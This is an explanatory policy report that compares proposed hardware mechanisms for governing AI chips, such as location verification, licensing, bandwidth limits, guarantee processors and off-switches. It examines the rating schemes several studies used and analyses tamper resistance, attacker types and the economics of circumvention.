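# How proposed AI chip governance mechanisms are assessed and compared

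## What is being compared, and by which criteria?

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature built into an AI chip, or into hardware attached to the chip, that reports on or limits the chip's use to serve a policy. AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed HEMs for tasks ranging from the modest, such as showing that a chip is not in a particular country, to the ambitious, such as enforcing a treaty on AI training. Several studies have since tried to rate the proposals. For instance, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of governing computing hardware on a four-step scale from deployable today to speculative.

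### Why put a policy into a chip

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but mostly through controls at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials have a reliable way to track who holds a chip after export. Exporters check each buyer against a government blacklist, but anyone willing to break the law can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

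Because officials cannot tell a harmless user from a dangerous one, licence requirements cover every shipment of chips above a certain performance level, which gives foreign firms a reason to design American suppliers out of their products. CNAS expects the burden of these requirements to grow, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less hardware.

A related problem is that agreements about AI need evidence of compliance. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), yet, as Ansari notes, regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Those figures may be enough when a regulator can fine the company, but they are much less likely to be enough between rivals. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara,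 Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how each party suspects the others of breaking the rules, fears falling behind, and races ahead. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for one of the designs described below, similarly argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure everyone that no credible effort could flout them. Inspectors with full access to a developer's code could provide that assurance, but they would also learn its secrets. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, presents hardware as the way to avoid choosing between no oversight and intrusive oversight.

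Chips suit governance because they are physical objects made by few companies, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave almost all other computing unaffected. As precedents for the technology, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) mentions the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and Google's remote checks for compromised chips in its data centres. However, much of the existing work on chip security protects a chip's user against outsiders, while in chip governance the user may be the attacker.

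### The security terms

Nearly all the designs depend on digital signatures. A signing key is a secret number used to mark messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the mark, but nobody without the secret can forge it. A chip may hold its own signing key, so that others can verify its messages, or only an authority's public key, so that it can verify the authority's permissions.

Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. With secure boot, the hardware checks at start-up that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and does not run it otherwise. Many devices add rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with known flaws. The component that all these checks ultimately rely on is called the root of trust. In the H100, the root of trust rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

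Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity, software or state, which a distant party can verify. A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines attestation with secrecy: it is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's owner and can prove what it runs. Cloud computing drove much of the interest in such hardware, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, because a cloud company otherwise has privileged access to whatever its customers run. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.)

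### The six designs

Location verification calculates the maximum distance between a chip and a server in a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is far more precise, but an attacker can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. Senator Tom Cotton's bill on location verification, the Chip Security Act, does not prescribe a method, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification"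 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

TEE-based workload attestation is a way to check what a chip computes. A developer runs a training job or a safety test inside the TEE, and the hardware signs a statement about it, for example that the job stayed under a compute limit or that the test gave a certain result. A regulator can check the statement without seeing the model. Ansari thinks the method is better suited for now to bounded checks on single chips than to the largest training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips.

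Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a signed licence. Each licence covers a set amount of work, which a meter counts down. When that amount is used up, the chip slows or stops until its operator loads another licence. Every licence carries the chip's identity number, which prevents an operator from using it on many chips, and a running count, which prevents the operator from loading it twice.

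Bandwidth limits rely on the fact that chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results over very fast links. In the fixed-set version, those links work only among a pre-approved group of chips, and connections outside the group stay slow. This caps the size of the cluster an owner can assemble. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which a regulator could authorise a different cap later.

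The guarantee processor comes from a family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It is a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that checks the chip's work against rules. A group of stakeholders fixed in advance can approve new rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for the processor's design to be open source so that outsiders can look for back doors.

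*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading enforcement across the chip in thousands of small circuits. Each circuit controls an essential step, such as routing data, and stops performing it when its allowance reaches zero. The allowance is zero at power-on, falls with every operation, and rises only when the circuit receives a licence signed for a random number it has just generated, so old licences can't be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the working logic beside them, whereas a licensing scheme in firmware may fail at a single point.

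These six mechanisms differ in kind, and some overlap. Location verification does one job, while a guarantee processor is a platform that could do that job and several others. A TEE can be a component of location verification, since it can hold the key that signs the replies. A flaw in a TEE may therefore lower the score that another mechanism deserves, even when a study rates the two separately.

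### Seven criteria

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for FlexHEG. The first five concern what the system can do. Nearly all the others fit under seven headings, most of which O'Gara and colleagues also discuss as challenges for HEMs in general.

| Criterion | Question it answers | A possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | What must an attacker spend to defeat the mechanism, and would anyone notice? | Dollars and months for the first chip, then dollars for each further chip, for a stated class of attacker |
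| Performance overhead | How much useful work does the chip lose? | Percentage loss of speed on a fixed workload; false stoppages per chip per year |
| Added cost | What do the extra parts, power, engineering and administration cost? | Dollars per chip, or percentage of total data-centre cost |
| Privacy exposure | What do outsiders learn about the chip's user when the mechanism works as designed? | Items and bytes of data per report, and number of recipients |
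| Trust assumptions | Which parties must behave honestly, and which components must be sound? | A list of both, with the smallest number of failures that breaks the mechanism |
| Retrofit feasibility | Can chips already made or sold receive the mechanism? | Percentage of installed computing power that an update or add-on could reach |
| Time to deployment | How long until enough chips carry the mechanism? | Years to a working product, plus years until a stated share of computing power has it |

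Tamper resistance should be measured by both the cost of developing an attack and the cost of repeating it on each chip. A firmware flaw may cost a great deal to find and almost nothing to exploit again, while an attacker who edits circuits with an ion beam must repeat the work on every chip. The type of attacker matters as much, since a defence that stops a company may not stop a state. Whether a device reveals or responds to tampering is a separate question. A tamper-evident device keeps detectable traces of an attack, and a tamper-responsive device erases its secrets or disables itself.

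The worst part of a mechanism's performance overhead may not show up in its average slowdown. If a tamper sensor gives one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips will average 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, and each may interrupt a training job.

There is no natural threshold for acceptable added cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept an extra 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% if the project had high-level backing. A mechanism could therefore be too expensive as a voluntary feature but acceptable if a treaty required it.

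Privacy exposure and trust assumptions are easy to confuse. Privacy exposure covers what a mechanism discloses in normal operation. For example, the requests for fresh licences from Petrie's off-switch amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which could worry the operator of a data centre that has no outside connection. Trust assumptions cover what the user or the regulator must accept without proof. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats as an early example of the backlash that embedded security features can provoke. Even a chip that discloses nothing may lose buyers who cannot confirm this. A regulator that locates a chip by timing its signed reply must assume that the signing key has never left the chip, because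 the timing shows only where the key is. For this reason, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by quirks of their hardware in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

Retrofit feasibility and time to deployment overlap, since a mechanism that can be added to existing chips through a firmware update also tends to be ready sooner. But a mechanism that needs a new chip design could be ready quickly and still cover little of the world's computing power for years, until owners replace their older chips.

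### Effectiveness comes first

None of the seven criteria measures whether a mechanism would be effective. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, argues that policymakers should decide which assurance they want before choosing a mechanism that can supply it. On this view, a mechanism that cannot supply that assurance is ruled out, however well it scores on other criteria. For example, a location check cannot show what a chip in a permitted country computes, even if the check is cheap and private. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also starts with goals, placing location verification and metering under oversight, and fixed sets, bandwidth limits and offline licensing under rule enforcement.

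How well a mechanism must perform also depends on its goal. IAPS distinguishes showing that a chip is outside a restricted country from locating a chip that could be anywhere. It considers a solution to the first task probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but sees unresolved problems with the second. Imprecision is therefore a much weaker objection to using the method against smuggling than to using it to locate chips anywhere. The tamper protection required also depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what a developer has done, but a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive one, because an owner could otherwise break the seal openly and keep using the chip. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocked a dozen at great expense would not have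 defeated it.

A mechanism's effectiveness can also change while the hardware stays the same. Bandwidth limits work only while large training runs need fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If such methods become good enough for the most capable models, O'Gara and colleagues expect them to weaken cluster limits and workload attestation more than licensing and location checks.

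## Which rating schemes exist, and how were the ratings reached?

The rating schemes published so far cover only some of the seven criteria. Most give each mechanism a single grade for how close it is to use. Small teams assigned these grades after reading the literature, usually with some expert advice, and did not test hardware. The grades therefore depend heavily on how each team worded its scale and which version of a mechanism it had in mind.

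### What the grades mean

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compared ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, from satellite images to chip tracking. They drew the list from papers on AI and arms control and from informal interviews, and they do not present the process as systematic. They rated each method by whether it needs little, some or significant further research. They rely heavily on precedent. They justify their ratings of whistleblowers and financial intelligence by saying that both have a history of use, whereas chip location tracking and chip-based reporting still need research on the hardware itself. The text describes ten methods, but a table of limitations has twelve entries because it splits chip-based reporting in two and adds national intelligence services.

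Three months later, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, graded a much longer list of "building blocks", including 37 for locating chips. A grade of High means they know of no major technological hurdle. Medium means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Low covers very difficult technical projects and mechanisms that face unusual political resistance. Each grade comes with a range of years for designing and deploying the mechanism.

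These grades assume that governments everywhere are as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the grades. A mechanism can get a High or Medium grade even if it is not available now or is unlikely to withstand attack. Location tracking by timed signals gets High, although they estimate that it would take two to four years. Firmware-based licences for existing chips get Medium, although they think these are very unlikely to be secure against states, the attackers they ask readers to imagine throughout.

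A mechanism's grade is also not always consistent with the grades of its parts. Scher and Thiergart grade the feasibility of timed location tracking High but that of secure signing on the chip only Medium, even though the tracking depends on a secure signing key. A mechanism can hardly be more feasible than a part it needs, so the High grade may refer to the timing method alone.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also used the ratings High, Medium and Low, but defined them differently. They graded 35 interventions that could help governments halt dangerous AI development, most of which have nothing to do with chip design. High means there are no technological hurdles, and Medium means that real-world use would take significant effort. Low means that a mechanism lacks even a functional prototype and that important aspects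 of it remain undefined. Fifteen interventions are rated High, twelve Medium and eight Low. The three that rely on HEMs are all rated Low. They are locating chips, monitoring or restricting their use, and checking that new chips contain the agreed mechanism.

In the same study, Barnett and colleagues also judged whether five plans for governing AI require each intervention, may require it, or would merely benefit from it. The plans include a moratorium on making new AI chips and a strategy of deterrence between states. The researchers conclude that most of the plans depend on interventions with Low readiness, but describe all their assessments as preliminary best estimates.

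### Twenty mechanisms on one scale

Ansari's April 2026 study tied the grades to technology readiness levels (TRLs), an established nine-step scale of maturity that runs from a basic principle (1) to proven operation (9). The currently deployable tier corresponds to levels 7–9, near-term to 4–6, "requires R&D" to 2–3, and speculative to 1. Ansari reviewed work on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering papers on hardware security and chip supply chains, and merged overlapping proposals. Of the resulting 20 mechanisms, seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about its use, and seven enforce rules.

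Some mechanisms have different grades for different versions or conditions. Workload classification infers from signals such as power use and network traffic whether a cluster is training an AI model. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, so Ansari rates the method as deployable where cloud customers cooperate. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and Ansari rates a version that could handle them as only near-term.

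Because of such splits, the 20 mechanisms occupy 26 places in Ansari's summary of the tiers. The table below divides those places according to whether the measure works through the chip. It counts proof of training as a chip measure, since the version meant for regulators relies on chip firmware. (Proof of training means records from which an inspector can confirm how a developer trained a model.)

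| Tier | Measures outside the chip | Measures that work through the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (TRL 7–9) | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative customers; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; compute licensing through reports | None |
| Near-term (TRL 4–6) | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; chip registry; external limits on networking; supply-chain controls | Software-based location tracking; remote attestation using existing TEEs |
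| Requires R&D (TRL 2–3) | None | On-chip metering; TEE workload attestation; proof of training; guarantee-processor claims; remote attestation that resists strong attackers; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative (TRL 1) | None | Chip-level bandwidth limits; control of training runs by several parties; remote disablement, as a political matter |

All the chip features are rated below the top tier, and they are the only entries in the bottom two. Much of the spread in the ratings therefore reflects the difference between administrative measures, many of them already in use, and chip features that mostly do not exist yet. This is useful to a government that wants to know what it can do this year, but much less useful for choosing between HEMs. Of the six designs compared here, software-based location verification is rated near-term, the chip-level bandwidth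 limit is rated speculative, and the other four are rated as requiring R&D. The guarantee processor and the off-switch are both in this last group, so their tier does not help a government decide which one to fund.

Ansari then graded each mechanism's fit with four scenarios as "strong fit", "applicable with caveats" or "limited applicability". For regulation within one country, the best fits are cloud records, customer identity checks, workload classification, TEE attestation and compute licensing. For an agreement between two states, Ansari favours location tracking, remote attestation, export controls and supply-chain controls. Companies that regulate themselves can use only measures that need no legal mandate, such as refusing cloud access.

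Ansari's fourth scenario is a multilateral treaty with its own verification body. The treaty would rely on on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. Four of these six still require R&D. Ansari's central finding is therefore that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, and may not be ready until after chip manufacturing has spread to more countries. Ansari advises governments to fund the research rather than pass laws that assume it will succeed. The research priorities are metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and hardware-enforced licensing.

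### How well the finding holds up

The mechanisms a treaty needs depend on how much physical access its members allow. The other two mechanisms in Ansari's treaty group are much closer to use, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For instance, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. States that accept such inspections could begin with mature methods. The mismatch is most serious for treaties that allow little physical access, because they would need chip features that nobody has built.

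Ansari's two sets of grades are also not independent, because the grades for fit already take feasibility into account. This overlap probably did not cause the mismatch, since it should have lowered the fit grades of immature mechanisms, but it makes a strong fit hard to interpret when the mechanism does not exist. Ansari also describes the five best fits for domestic regulation as deployable or near-term, yet one of them, TEE attestation, is in the R&D tier.

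Ansari graded each mechanism's feasibility by its most advanced publicly documented state, but took the more conservative view where sources disagreed. Ansari does not seem to have applied the second rule everywhere. On physical inspection, Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who see no technological hurdles, but also Wasil and colleagues, who think some research is still necessary, and a framework for AI audits whose authors consider its most demanding inspections not yet feasible. Ansari still graded physical inspection "currently deployable". These sources may have different kinds of inspection in mind, but then inspection should have had two grades, as location tracking does.

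Ansari's rating of remote attestation through cryptographic licences raises the same doubt. Ansari places the mechanism one or two tiers above the lowest, depending on the attacker it must resist. But one of Ansari's sources calls remote enforcement by hardware highly speculative and unproven, which would seem to fit the lowest tier.

Political judgements enter some of the technical grades. Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, because many states would reject a foreign-controlled switch. TRLs have no step for political acceptance, so the second grade does not belong on the same scale. Ansari rates customer identity checks as near-term, despite calling them technically straightforward for a single cloud provider, because the difficulty is coordinating many providers. An agreement between governments could immediately raise either grade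 without any engineering. Scher and Thiergart's "Low" rating has the same ambiguity. Ansari also acknowledges that the study does not model who would support or oppose each mechanism, so the political grades have a weaker basis than the technical ones.

Doubts about effectiveness may have influenced the grade for chip-level bandwidth limits. Ansari notes that no published analysis shows which limit would stop the largest training runs without hindering legitimate work, and that new training methods need less bandwidth. Both are good reasons to hesitate before adopting the mechanism, but neither shows that it would be hard to build. The off-switch has a more detailed published design, which may justify its higher tier, although nobody has manufactured either mechanism.

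The tiers do not account for cost. Ansari lists chip area, power consumption and manufacturing complexity among the omitted factors, and expects them to affect companies' willingness to adopt a mechanism. The tiers also exclude privacy and classes of attacker, which Ansari discusses separately. Anyone who wanted an overall ranking would have to add these criteria and decide how much weight to give each.

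Ansari assigned all the grades alone, from public sources, without formally consulting experts or obtaining an independent review of readiness. Ansari acknowledges this and notes that chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than published work suggests. With only one rater, we cannot tell how often a second reader of the same papers would have chosen a different tier. Having more authors does not necessarily solve this problem. In Scher and Thiergart's study, Scher did most of the analysis, according to its statement of contributions.

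### One mechanism, several grades

Location verification shows most clearly how far two schemes can diverge.

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | High | Low | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance |
| TEE workload attestation | Medium, for the TEE itself | Low | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Medium, for firmware on existing chips | Low | Requires R&D |
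| Guarantee processor | Medium | Low | Requires R&D |

Location verification was rated High in November 2024 and Low in July 2025, in two studies that Scher co-wrote. The rating fell because the scales use different criteria, not because the technology had gone backwards. On the first scale, a mechanism gets High if engineers know how to build it, even if the work will take years, while on the second, a mechanism without a functional prototype gets Low, even if the remaining work is simple. A mechanism with a clear design and no prototype could therefore correctly receive both grades.

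The two teams also graded slightly different things. Scher and Thiergart considered the timing method and mentioned the security of the chip's key in a note. Barnett and colleagues made a more demanding request, for secure hardware features that would verify a chip's location and status, and gave the guarantee processor as an example. Ansari's double grade reflects this difference better than either single grade because it separates the timing method from the protection around it.

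Barnett and colleagues graded all HEMs that monitor or restrict what a chip does as one entry, so the Low grades in the other three rows are not separate judgments of each design. Licensing by firmware update and a sealed guarantee processor therefore share a grade, although they differ greatly in how much new hardware they need.

The schemes agree more on bandwidth limits when limits in the chip are separated from limits in the data centre's network. Scher and Thiergart consider network limits promising because they need only minor changes to existing technology, along with inspections and cameras. Barnett and colleagues include them among the data-centre controls that they grade High. Ansari calls limits outside the chip near-term and chip-level limits speculative. There is therefore very little disagreement between the ratings "bandwidth limits: speculative" and "interconnect limits: High",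 since the first refers to the chip and the second to the network.

The schemes share authors and sources, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Barnett also co-wrote the survey by Wasil and colleagues. Ansari cites the Low grade from Barnett and colleagues when discussing on-chip metering, and cites both earlier teams on inspections. All three later schemes draw on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and on Petrie's work. When several schemes rate HEMs as immature, they are therefore partly repeating one another. The rating is still plausible, since nobody has pointed to a finished guarantee processor or off-switch.

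A single readiness grade can also hide whether anyone can check the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, covers hardware-enabled mechanisms in one section and the verifiability of hardware in another. The distinction matters most between rivals, who may suspect back doors in each other's chips.

### Asking experts

Workshops bring in people who know how attackers break hardware. In April 2024 RAND, an American research institute, held one at which 13 experts considered four mechanisms through three activities, and it published the results in June 2025. The study by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It sets out the technical details, possible attacks and open research questions for four classes of mechanism: verifiable training and inference, verifiable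 cluster configuration, location verification, and offline licensing.

This format suits a young field because engineers can use the open questions to decide what to work on next, which they can't do with a grade of Medium. O'Gara and colleagues also devote a chapter to components that several mechanisms share, such as secure meters, clocks and tamper protection. If a shared component fails, several mechanisms fail with it, and separate grades would not show this. However, the format provides no ranking for a policymaker who has to choose one mechanism.

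*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, comes closest to a comparison on several criteria. It evaluates each mechanism's effectiveness, rate of false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. The researchers started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to break verification into smaller goals. They compiled candidate mechanisms from the literature, then looked for ways to defeat each one and improved the outlined designs as they went. They also held 18 interviews with experts to validate their findings, rather than to collect scores.

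The assessments therefore apply to improved versions of the mechanisms, which may do better than the original proposals. The paper then groups the more promising mechanisms into six largely independent layers. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies have not been built or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Because the grouping leaves out weaker candidates, it is more helpful for designing a combination of safeguards than for ranking individual mechanisms.

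None of these studies used formal elicitation, in which a set procedure governs how experts give and revise their judgements. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or most confidently, which can be large at a workshop.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) applied the method to AI policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them over the three rounds. They gave their highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose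 risks, and their lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

This method would address two weaknesses of the existing schemes, although these results do not rank chip designs. The experts judged desirability separately from feasibility, and the successive rounds showed how their opinions changed. However, a panel from one country is a poor guide to what rival states would accept. The results also appeared more than a year after the experts answered, which is a long time for political forecasts about AI.

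A Delphi study of HEMs would have to specify the version of each mechanism, the attacker and the policy goal before asking experts for grades. Otherwise their grades would differ for the same reasons that those in the published schemes do. The study would not replace building prototypes and attacking them, because where no working device exists, 24 experts would have to rely on much the same papers as one expert.

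### The schemes side by side

The table leaves out the Oxford report and RAND's 2024 workshop. It includes the Delphi study to illustrate a method, although that study did not rate HEMs.

| Study | Who judged, and how | What they judged | Scale or criteria | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, August 2024 | Four authors; literature and informal interviews | 10 verification methods, 2 of them chip-based | Little, some or significant research needed | Chip-based methods still need hardware research |
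| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Two authors; literature and discussions with experts | Dozens of building blocks, 37 for locating chips | High, Medium or Low, plus years | Verification is likely feasible with strong political will, but most approaches need years of research |
| O'Gara and colleagues, 2025 | Ten authors; workshop across several disciplines | 4 classes of HEM | Discussion of feasibility, attacks and open questions | Tamper resistance, privacy and adaptability need more research |
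| Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | Three authors; preliminary best estimates | 35 interventions, 3 of them reliant on HEMs | High, Medium or Low readiness; importance to five plans | All three HEM entries are Low, and most plans need some Low interventions |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | Literature review, with 18 interviews to validate findings | Verification mechanisms, then combinations of them | Effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost | Six largely independent layers could eventually work, but many technologies are unbuilt |
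| Romanosky and colleagues, 2026 | 24 experts; three-round Delphi study in early 2025 | 11 categories of law and policy | Desirability and feasibility | Disclosure incentives and voluntary standards rank highest |
| Ansari, April 2026 | One author; literature review | 20 mechanisms, many of them outside the chip | Four tiers based on TRLs; fit to four scenarios | The mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature |

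## How is resistance to tampering rated, and against whom?

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering is beyond the budget of only some relevant attackers. A rating such as "highly secure" therefore means little without a specified attacker.

Engineers usually name the attacker they are defending against, and the attackers they exclude can matter more than the ones they include. For example, *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes using performance monitors built into AI hardware to catch faults that an attacker induces in a running model. The design covers attackers who work through software or disturb the memory, but not invasive physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company protecting its own data centre, but not for a regulator guarding against the owner. CNAS similarly says that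 companies do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### Who the attackers are

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in firmware or in the logic that checks licences, and existing techniques such as secure boot can stop them in principle. Tier 2 consists of well-funded non-state groups in countries that leave them alone. They could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment.

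Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They could take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. A state poses a more serious danger if it inserts a back door during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it.

The standard depends on the attacker's tier. Getting around the mechanism should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with it. For states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence that someone can find later.

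These tiers rank attackers by their resources, but attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and in an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care about being discovered. A state could switch from covert to open attacks. Petrie and Aarne think a state that secretly cheats on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, while one that openly breaks it might use thousands.

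Ansari's standard for states is that tampering should leave evidence, which works only while a state still wants to hide its tampering. That standard is too weak for the off-switch, one of the mechanisms Ansari recommends for treaties, because an off-switch would matter most once a state had stopped pretending to comply.

Companies may also be more capable than Tier 1 suggests. Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed. But they expect a company to keep any such group small, because each extra person could become a whistleblower.

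The assumed attacker differs in other studies. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious test. Scher and Thiergart imagine state attackers with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on cheating. A state can do more with a billion dollars than a private group can, and it may also know of secret weaknesses in cryptography or have people inside the factory.

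RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses a finer scale, which matches five levels of protection for research secrets to five levels of attacker. It separates a leading state's ordinary operations from its top-priority ones, which could involve a thousand experts for several years. Ansari's third tier combines the two, although a chip might well withstand the ordinary operations but not the top-priority ones.

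### Preventing, responding to and revealing an attack

A mechanism can try to prevent tampering, respond to it, or merely reveal it. The right response depends on what the mechanism protects. To keep data confidential, a tamper-responsive device can erase its keys, as some commercial security modules already do. To limit how the chip is used, the device must disable itself before the attacker can disable the limit, so its sensors need power at all times, even during shipping.

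O'Gara and colleagues discuss reducing this dependence on power with a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations. Here the variations are in the enclosure itself, so damaging it destroys the key even when the device is off. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks. They also point out that losing the key disables a chip only if the key protects something the chip needs to run. If that is firmware common to all chips, one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it for every device.

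Ansari argues by analogy with nuclear inspection that chip governance should aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material, but its seals, cameras and inspections make it likely that someone will notice. CNAS recommends tamper evidence as a relatively feasible early step where occasional inspections are possible, with tamper-proofing to follow so that inspections become less necessary.

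Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *a* of the chips shows signs of tampering, and inspectors pick *k* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips. Checking 60 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the seals reveal only half of all attacks, the chance is still 78%. Imperfect seals can therefore be good enough, and Petrie and Aarne reach a similar conclusion about Cold War seals. Attackers can apparently defeat some of these, but would struggle to do so across much of a data centre without anyone noticing.

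The same check has only about a 6% chance of success if the owner has altered ten chips. Tamper evidence therefore works well for rules that an owner can break only by altering thousands of chips, but it is a poor way to protect a secret that an attacker could steal from a single chip.

The nuclear analogy is also weaker on timing, because chips are ready to use as soon as an owner has unlocked them, and a training run can be short. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. An annual inspection could find conclusive evidence of tampering, but many months after the forbidden model was finished. Inspections would need to be more frequent, or cameras would have to monitor the chips between visits.

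The *flex HEGs memo*, the August 2024 proposal for a guarantee processor, sets a much stricter standard. It requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. It argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if the violation has already led to a catastrophe. The proposal also aims to avoid chip registries, location checks and human inspections, so the device itself would have to provide all the security.

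No existing enclosure seems to meet that standard. Petrie and Aarne, writing about the same family of designs eight months later, think state attackers can probably defeat even the best ones. Their standard is instead that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. A guarantee processor could meet this standard but not the memo's, so two studies could rate the same device very differently even if they agreed on the technical facts.

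### When an attack pays

The idea that circumvention should cost more than it is worth can be made precise. Suppose an attacker pays *F* once to develop an attack and *m* to carry it out on each chip, and gains *v* from each unrestricted chip. Unlocking *N* chips costs *F* + *mN* and yields *vN*, so the attack pays when

*F*/*N* + *m* < *v*

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a fixed cost *F* of $10 million and a further cost *m* of $500 per chip, and that each compromised chip is worth *v* = $20,000 to the attacker. The attack costs $1,500 per chip for 10,000 chips, which is very profitable, but $100,500 per chip for 100 chips, which loses money. The attacker breaks even at *F*/(*v* − *m*), or about 513 chips. If *m* is instead $30,000, the attack is unprofitable at any scale, because each additional chip costs more to compromise than it is worth.

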